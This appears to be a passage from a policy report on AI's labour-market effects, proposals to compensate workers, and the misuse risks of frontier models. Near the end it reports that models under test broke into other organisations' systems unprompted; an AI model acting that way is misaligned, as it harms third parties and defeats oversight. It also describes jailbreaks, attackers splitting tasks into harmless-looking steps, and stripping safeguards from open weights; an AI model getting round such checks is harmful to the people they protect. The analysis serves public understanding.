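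Remote work may also have reduced junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, thinks it is a more likely cause than AI because junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Managers find it harder to train newcomers over video calls. Researchers at the New York Fed compared younger and older workers in occupations equally exposed to AI and still found a gap, The Daily Upside reports. Something other than exposure is therefore hurting younger workers, but AI may still be a cause, because it could replace a beginner's work but not an expert's in the same occupation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, the 18-point decline they had found shrank to 15 points.

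Education is a bigger problem for the payroll study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted decline is 6 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for a separate reason, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in the Census Bureau's large national survey, at about 2 points (not clearly different from zero) compared with about 13 in the payroll sample.

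Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the update in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause, and that their estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Fairlie and Wu come closest to finding no effect. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the previous four years, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, although counting them raised the rate by nearly two points. But unemployment was already fairly high. SIEPR, an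 economic policy institute at Stanford, put the rate for new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series draws a similar conclusion because unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. That is good evidence of a general slowdown. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same split between more and less exposed jobs in occupations with few graduates, so the slowdown is probably not the full explanation. Employ America, a research group, finds that graduates' employment advantage over other workers had been shrinking since the 2010s, long before any of the causes discussed here.

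These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a shop would count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, be missing from the AI-exposed occupations in the payroll data, and appear with a lower income in the Census Bureau's data. AI probably explains some of the fall in junior office hiring, most plausibly in the past two years, but its share is unclear and could be well under half. None of the studies finds the mass unemployment that many people fear.

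### When automation creates jobs

Higher productivity means employers need fewer workers to produce the same amount, but it also lowers prices, which brings in more customers. Suppose AI raises output per worker in some trade 2.5-fold, and prices fall in proportion, to 40% of their old level. Whether the trade then employs more people or fewer depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if it is 1.5.

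These small changes compound over a large price cut. If the elasticity is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of 2.5 raised to the power of the elasticity. Each worker now produces 2.5 times as much, so employment changes by that factor divided by 2.5.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales (old level = 100) | Employment (old level = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 63 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 158 |

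So the same technology can cut jobs by more than a third in one trade and increase them by more than half in another. Demand for legal advice might have a high elasticity, because many people who need a lawyer cannot afford one. Demand for payroll processing probably has a low elasticity, because a company needs to run payroll only once a month, however cheap it becomes.

The calculation assumes that wages, hours and quality stay the same and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If firms keep some of it as profit, employment can fall instead of rising. For example, if the price falls only to 60% of its old level and the elasticity is 1.5, sales roughly double but employment still falls to 86% of its old level.

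People who lose their jobs in one trade can also find work in another. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 37% less in total on the cheaper product, and they can spend the difference on other things that people make. Jobs in factories, and later in offices, replaced much of the farm work that machines took over. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues write, human capability was general enough in earlier waves of technology for employment to continue and real wages to rise.

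### When AI can do every task

Both of these ways for people to stay employed depend on people still doing some of the work. In the example, each unit of output still needs 40% as much human time as before, so if sales grew tenfold, the trade would need four times as many people. Once AI can do every task in the trade for less than a person would cost, output needs no human time, and a tenfold rise in sales would require ten times as much AI but no more people. Moving to another trade doesn't help if AI is cheaper there too, and AI could also take the jobs in any new trade.

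Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology and may change the economy much faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if current trends continue, though he is not certain they will. He thinks such AI could cause mass unemployment even if it took part peacefully in the economy.

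Economists often reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, people could still have work even if AI could do all of it better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the surgeon's time is worth more in the operating theatre. Likewise, if computer chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. AI is not really cheaper at those remaining tasks, because using it for them means giving up something more valuable.

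Comparative advantage is a sound reason to expect some work for people, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same result. That limit would fall as companies build more chips and make models more efficient. People could then have a comparative advantage in something and still not earn enough from it to live on, which is why some proposals include long-term income support.

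The argument also limits what we can infer from today's employment figures. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a trade and a person must do the rest, so that each worker produces ten times as much. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would more than triple. If AI did 99% of the work, employment would be ten times its original level. If AI did all of it, employment would fall to zero. No real market would grow so smoothly, but the example shows that a trade could hire more and more people until AI learned the last task. Current data, whether healthy job numbers or a fall in junior hiring, are therefore weak evidence of how superintelligence would affect workers.

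### What might remain for people

Economists who doubt that AI will take over every task often point to services in which customers want a person. A parent may want a human teacher for a small child even if software teaches better, and people still pay to watch human chess players even though any laptop could beat them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list marriage therapists and mental health social workers among the desk-based jobs with relatively low exposure to AI. People might also spend much of their income on such services if AI made most other things very cheap. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians to perform as it did when it was written, so live music becomes more expensive relative to factory goods as factories improve.

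It is hard to predict how many jobs customers' preference for human service would support. Many customers say they prefer a human bank clerk but use the machine. The preference might also weaken if an AI therapist were available at midnight for a hundredth of the price. Customers would also struggle to pay for human company if most of them had lost their incomes.

In the near term, the need for physical work is a stronger obstacle to replacing workers with AI. Superintelligence is usually defined in terms of mental work, and an AI that can design a house still needs someone to build it. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the next decade's job growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. Physical processes also slow research, since a drug trial takes time however capable its designer is. But better AI would probably speed up the development of robots, and in the meantime former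 office workers would compete for manual jobs and could push down pay.

Legal obstacles may last longer, because they don't depend on what AI can do. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs in the McKinsey forecast require a credential or certificate, which a machine cannot currently hold in most professions. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American and European regulators, and he wants regulators to move faster as AI produces more candidates. A legislature could require a human doctor, judge or engineer to be responsible for certain decisions for as long as it liked. It would have to decide which of these requirements protect the public and which mainly protect jobs, and both kinds would raise prices and lengthen waits.

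## What do the proposals offer workers?

Laws requiring a human doctor, judge or engineer would protect only some occupations. For everyone else, most proposals accept that AI will take some jobs, and they would compensate workers with money, training or a share of the companies' profits. A few would slow AI down. Congress has started more modestly, by trying to find out how many jobs AI is taking.

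### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs and other job changes due to AI, and the department would publish the results. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in November 2025, and it went to the committee that handles labour policy. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by early December.

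New York has tried something similar since 2025, asking employers to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. No notice has cited AI so far, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet employers across the country have blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts this year, 21% of the total, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Blaming AI may impress investors but invite trouble from regulators, so neither figure is a good measure of how many jobs AI has displaced.

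The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a similar law, SB 951, which the governor signed in September. From July 2027, California employers must say when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. The state will publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills by the research group GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. A bigger problem is that junior employment has fallen mostly because companies are hiring fewer people, and layoff notices don't record reduced hiring. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, suggested a better measure to a Senate subcommittee in July, as Roll Call reported in *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Employers already report each worker's wages to the government. If they also reported the worker's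 occupation, researchers could see which jobs were growing or shrinking without asking companies to explain why.

### Anthropic's plan

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, in which the government does more as unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies |
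| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out | Government |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund | New taxes, possibly on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

Anthropic also wants the government to prepare now. Its proposals would require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models, and would set up a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. States would replace the old computer systems that run unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

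At 10% unemployment, the main change would be to make longer benefits automatic and uniform across states, so workers would not have to wait for Congress. Anthropic cites evidence from the 2008 recession and the pandemic that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. The monthly payments would also go to people who had searched for a first job without success. Ordinary unemployment insurance usually excludes them, and there is more evidence of harm to young people looking for a first job than to any other group.

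The plan is vaguest about the worst case. Anthropic doesn't say which historical peak in unemployment it means, and the rate was 14.8% in April 2020 but about 25% in the Great Depression. Benefits would gradually move towards the same amount for everyone, since basing them on old salaries becomes harder to justify after years without work. Wage insurance would pay more and last longer. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its other measures because they could strengthen the link between income and employment when that link may need to loosen. It lists possible taxes but says it is not yet ready to recommend any.

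Using unemployment as the trigger has drawn criticism because the rate misses graduates who stop looking for work or settle for part-time jobs. The Windfall Trust, a group that studies the economics of AI, therefore argues in *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* that hiring and labour force participation would give earlier warning. Anthropic would also watch participation and wages, but sets no thresholds for them. Senate Democrats chose a lower trigger in a bill that Ron Wyden introduced in October. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

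The Windfall Trust also complains that the government would end up paying for the damage. Anthropic says it is ready to pay its fair share and help fund the measures it recommends, but it has not said how much. It committed $350 million alongside the plan, with $200 million for research on promising policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. The Windfall Trust suggests that a better test of the company's sincerity is whether it gives the public shares when it sells stock.

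### Wage insurance, tax credits and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Suppose a worker loses a $60,000 job and finds another at $45,000. A scheme covering half the $15,000 gap would pay $7,500 a year and bring the worker's income to $52,500. Most schemes have a time limit and a cap. The US scheme for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid at most $10,000 over two years, so this worker would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

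The payment gives people a reason to accept a lower-paid job sooner, which can save the government money. If this worker went back to work ten weeks earlier, the government might save $4,500 in unemployment benefits (ten weeks at $450) and collect about $1,700 in tax (20% of ten weeks' pay). That would cover most of the first year's cost. If the worker would have taken the job just as soon without the payment, the whole payment would be an extra cost. According to Anthropic, American evidence suggests that the extra employment covers the cost of the scheme, while studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

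Wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who has never had a salary to insure. It would also fail in the extreme case where AI does everything more cheaply than people, because displaced workers would have no new job whose wages it could top up.

A retention credit reduces a company's taxes if it adopts AI but keeps its workers and moves them into substantially different roles. Anthropic reports that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock, but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. The government would also pay for workers whom the company would have kept anyway. According to a collection of policy ideas from Anthropic, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center would first address a bias in existing tax law, which lets a business deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but places many restrictions on deducting the cost of training its staff.

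Retraining has the longest record, and its results are modest. Anthropic combined 56 randomised American studies and found that offering someone a training place costs about $13,000 and raises their chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The government recovers more than half the cost through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. McKinsey estimates that about 11 million Americans might have to change occupation. Offering each of them a place would cost about $143 billion and, if the average result held, put an extra 220,000 to 330,000 people in work. Short programmes tied to particular employers have done better, but GovAI doubts that training could expand fast enough if AI's effects arrive quickly.

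### A share of the profits

Some proposals would give people an income from AI whether or not they work. The federal government already puts money into investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age, and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. A deposit of $1,000 earning 5% a year would grow to only about $2,400 after 18 years, which is less than three weeks' pay for the worker on $45,000 a year. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not make up for jobs lost soon.

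OpenAI published its own ideas in April 2026. It suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps on automated labour, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. It also proposed a four-day week without a pay cut and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would provide part of the fund's initial money. Altman called the document a starting point, and it commits OpenAI to very little.

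Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to hand over 50% of their stock as a one-time tax. The bill's summary puts the fund at $7 trillion. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Both the fund and the payments would shrink if AI share prices fell. The bill is as much about who controls AI as about income, because a government commission would vote with the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

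A full basic income would cost far more. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would take about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Alaska funds a much smaller version from a state fund of over $89 billion, built on oil money, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and he expects rapid growth to make it affordable. That is plausible if AI produces enormous profits and the United States can tax them, but today's economy could not easily support it.

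In August Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on AI, described in his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Large AI companies would pay according to their AI revenue or the value of the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) they sold, whichever was higher. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as house-building and child care. Casar argues that the tax would also offset the tax break companies get for automating a job. But a tax on all AI sales would fall equally on a hospital that used AI to treat more patients and a bank that used it to dismiss clerks. For open-weight models, the tax would apply only to companies that used them to cut workforce costs, so officials would again have to prove why a company had cut jobs.

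Unions have backed taxes on the industry but also want influence over how employers use AI. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would make AI companies pay for training and a stronger safety net. In statements that Kelly's office published with the bill, the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers both praised it for giving workers a say. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) goes further and proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help them recruit members. Anthropic promises to consult unions, but its plan gives them no formal role.

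### Would slowing AI protect jobs?

A ban on superintelligence would not stop employers from replacing people with today's models. To the extent that AI caused the fall in junior hiring, it did so through models that such a ban would still allow. Many companies have barely started to use these models. The Windfall Trust cites MIT research in which AI adoption among the large American companies in the S&P 500 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Even if developers stopped improving their models now, companies could keep replacing staff for years.

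A ban could prevent the extreme case, in which AI leaves most people without decently paid work. Someone who mainly fears that outcome has good reason to prefer a ban to any of the payments above. A ban would do much less for people looking for work in the near term, such as a junior accountant in 2027.

Slowing frontier AI development might help more people, because employers with enough time can cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, 4% of them retire or leave each year, and AI eventually removes the need for 300,000 jobs. Employers who stopped replacing leavers could cut those jobs in about nine years without dismissing anyone. If the change came within three years, only about 115,000 people would have left, and employers would lay off the other 185,000. But the slower approach would leave almost no openings for newcomers during those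 nine years, so it would protect existing workers at the expense of young people.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. If unemployment reached around 10%, it would support rules and incentives to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic's text is about the rollout of AI, although the Windfall Trust describes it as conditional support for slowing AI development. A government could slow rollout while companies kept training better models. Rules on rollout would also cover existing models, so they would protect jobs more directly than limits on frontier development.

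But delay would also postpone any new jobs and cheaper services that better AI might bring, and it would be of little use unless governments used the time to build a better safety net. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that if countries restrained AI research but kept adding computing power, progress would be much faster once their agreement collapsed. Workers might then face, in a year or two, changes that the slowdown was meant to spread over ten.

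Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use delay as leverage. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws with several protections. Those laws would have to ensure that AI's economic gains benefit workers, including through policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and ways to share the companies' wealth with the public. Congress might decide that a retention credit was enough, although a strict reading would require preventing such displacement altogether, which no government knows how to do. Congress would decide whether the conditions had been met, because the moratorium would end only when a new law expressly ended it.

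The moratorium would let existing data centres keep running, so it would not stop the job losses that today's models can cause. It might still help some workers by making computing power scarcer and so more expensive. If doing a task with AI cost $20 instead of $2, an employer would have more reason to pay a person to do it.

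## How dangerous is misuse of frontier models?

More expensive computing power might protect some jobs, but it would hardly discourage thieves who expect to steal millions. The important question about misuse is how much a model adds to what such people can already do, which researchers call uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as any gain in ability that comes from having AI, so the term applies to doctors as well as terrorists.

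Researchers usually measure how much a model helps with misuse by giving one group the model and the internet, giving a similar group only the internet, and setting both the same task. If 6% of the first group and 3% of the second succeed, the success rate is twice as high with the model, but 94% of the people who used it still failed. When so few people succeed, a trial needs a very large number of participants to distinguish a real doubling from chance.

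Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk. The expected harm from a type of attack is roughly the number of people who try it, times their chance of success, times the damage each success causes. Trials mostly estimate how a model changes the chance of success. A model could also increase the number of people who try, by making an attack look feasible to people who would never have considered it, but this is much harder to test.

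Uplift also varies with the user. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still holds them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to make better use of the same information. States may gain relatively less because they start with more, but a modest improvement could matter more when used by specialists with advanced laboratories.

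### Cyberattacks

The evidence is clearest for cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it gets in. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start.

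Sceptics suspected that Mythos's cyber capabilities had been exaggerated. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the two skills separately. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no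 evidence that it beat earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and more accurate judgements of which flaws were serious. Skill at building exploits helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The simulated networks had no active defenders to notice an intruder and respond, and Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

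OpenAI reached a similar point in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

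After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at this level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged the result itself, but its finding is more credible because the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI has since released the model with extra safeguards.

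Attackers already use less capable models. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. That figure does not measure uplift, because skilled state hackers might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though probably more slowly. Claude's reports also listed login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

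The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what AI contributed to an attack. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). In November Futurism reported on Binance's investigation, which described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

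People could attribute all or none of the $6.3 billion loss to AI, because the thieves used an AI tool but might have found another way in. The FBI had also blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Stricter rules on what a company lets its own AI tools do might have addressed the weakness Segal described, but limits on which models attackers can use would not have.

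### Biological weapons

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work with safe materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), the largest laboratory trial, gave people with little experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) set problems that people could solve on a computer.

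*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, in which a team led by Amazon asked non-experts to write attack plans. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much smaller trial of the company's open-weight model, Beam.

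| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models and internet, or internet only | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Models, or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, about 140 of them on biology | A model, or a search engine only | No material uplift in biology; material uplift for radiological weapons |
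| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam, or the open-weight model Kimi K3 | No material uplift |

The first two studies used many of the same models, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also made mistakes that novices could not easily spot. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

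The laboratory result offers limited reassurance because only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by tracking 22 steps. On 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted a much larger one, with 27% of people with models and 12% of those without completing the core tasks.

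Gupta and colleagues set a high threshold for "material" uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. A model could fall below this threshold and still be of some help. The model met the threshold for radiological weapons, but Amazon added safeguards and found that the retested model no longer did.

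Some earlier results were more worrying. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons, and found notable uplift. Zhang and colleagues write that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They note, though, that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

These studies may overstate the danger of a real attack. The laboratory volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Nobody carried out the written plans, so the specialists could only estimate whether the plans would work.

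The studies could also understate the danger. Today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, and the participants were novices, whereas a trained biologist who wanted to cause harm would be more likely to succeed. Small trials are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a model raised the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, a trial of 153 people would almost certainly miss it, yet the expected number of deaths from such attempts would triple. The studies are fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence about what a skilled person could do with a current model.

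### Safeguards and open-weight models

Companies use several safeguards at once. They train models to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen what users ask and what the model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June, it sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

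Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, which is one reason to combine refusals with monitoring.

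Many dangerous requests look like legitimate ones. The hackers in the 2025 campaign told Claude they worked for a security company and split the attack into harmless-looking steps. Stricter screening would catch more of these attacks but also block more honest work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt people defending their own systems.

Most of these safeguards stop working once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, because the developer no longer controls access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can often undo the model's training to refuse, too. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it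 didn’t*.

In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed frontier models on cyber capabilities, based on results for GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If these estimates are right and the gap does not change, restricting a closed model gives defenders roughly half a year before attackers can download something similar.

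Z.ai considered its model GLM-5.3 so capable at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights for anyone to use. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits AISI's finding that safeguards did little to impede its tests of other open-weight models.

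Mozilla publishes some security fixes before it sends them to Firefox users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that the model GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software makers could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner.

Supporters of open release reply that each new model should be judged by what it adds to the models people can already download. Reflection AI used this "marginal risk" approach and rated Beam's risk as limited. The comparison is reasonable for a single model, since withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from the internet. But the baseline rises with every release, so ten models could each be slightly more dangerous than the last without any counting as a material change, even if the tenth was far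 more dangerous than the first. A trial that compares two open-weight models, with no internet-only group, cannot detect this cumulative increase.

### The benefits for defenders

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argued for releasing GLM-5.3 on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and should not have to rely on a few companies for access. This is a serious argument because volunteers maintain a lot of the software that large companies use. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long test attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with about $85 with Claude. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to anyone.

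Attackers benefit from lower prices too, but defenders have some advantages in software. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs the update. Project Glasswing let defenders find thousands of flaws before comparable models were widely available. But finding flaws only helps if people fix them, and many organisations take months to install updates.

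Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and even a fast vaccine programme takes months to develop a vaccine and produce enough of it. Six months of early access therefore helps defenders much less against a new disease than against a software flaw. This makes open release harder to justify for a model that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon than for one that is only good at hacking.

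### Limits on building or limits on release?

Attackers usually need access to a model to misuse it, so release is the natural point to impose limits. Amodei proposes letting governments block or reverse a model's release if outside testing finds an unacceptable risk in areas including cybersecurity and biological weapons. He would also require strong protection for the weights, because a thief who copied them could use the model without the developer's safeguards. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI starts to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material.

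Such rules would only delay access unless they covered open-weight developers before they publish a model, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that governments can no longer keep these hacking skills from malicious users. That is probably right about the skills open-weight models already have, but the flaws found through Glasswing show that delay can still be useful.

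A limit on building more capable models would prevent some misuse that release rules cannot, including misuse by people who steal a model, by a company's own staff, or by a government with privileged access. But it would also deprive defenders of better tools, and attackers would still have today's open-weight models. Such a limit makes most sense if companies cannot protect their weights from foreign intelligence agencies, or if defenders could not make good use of a head start.

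For cyberattacks, the evidence so far seems to favour limits on releasing models, combined with better security and faster repairs. The case for limits on building models is stronger in biology, where defence is slower and one successful attack could kill many people, though the trials have not shown that current models are dangerous enough to require such limits. A developer might also avoid the problem more easily by leaving the most dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data, if the model could not work it out from the rest.

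OpenAI also added safeguards while it was developing Astra, before outsiders could use the model, in case Astra attacked other systems without anyone telling it to. Neither kind of release rule would cover that risk.

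## Why do many of the calls concern loss of human control?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to attack them. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned for years that people could lose control of much more capable systems. The incidents did limited damage, but they gave lawmakers something concrete to cite.

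### How people could lose control

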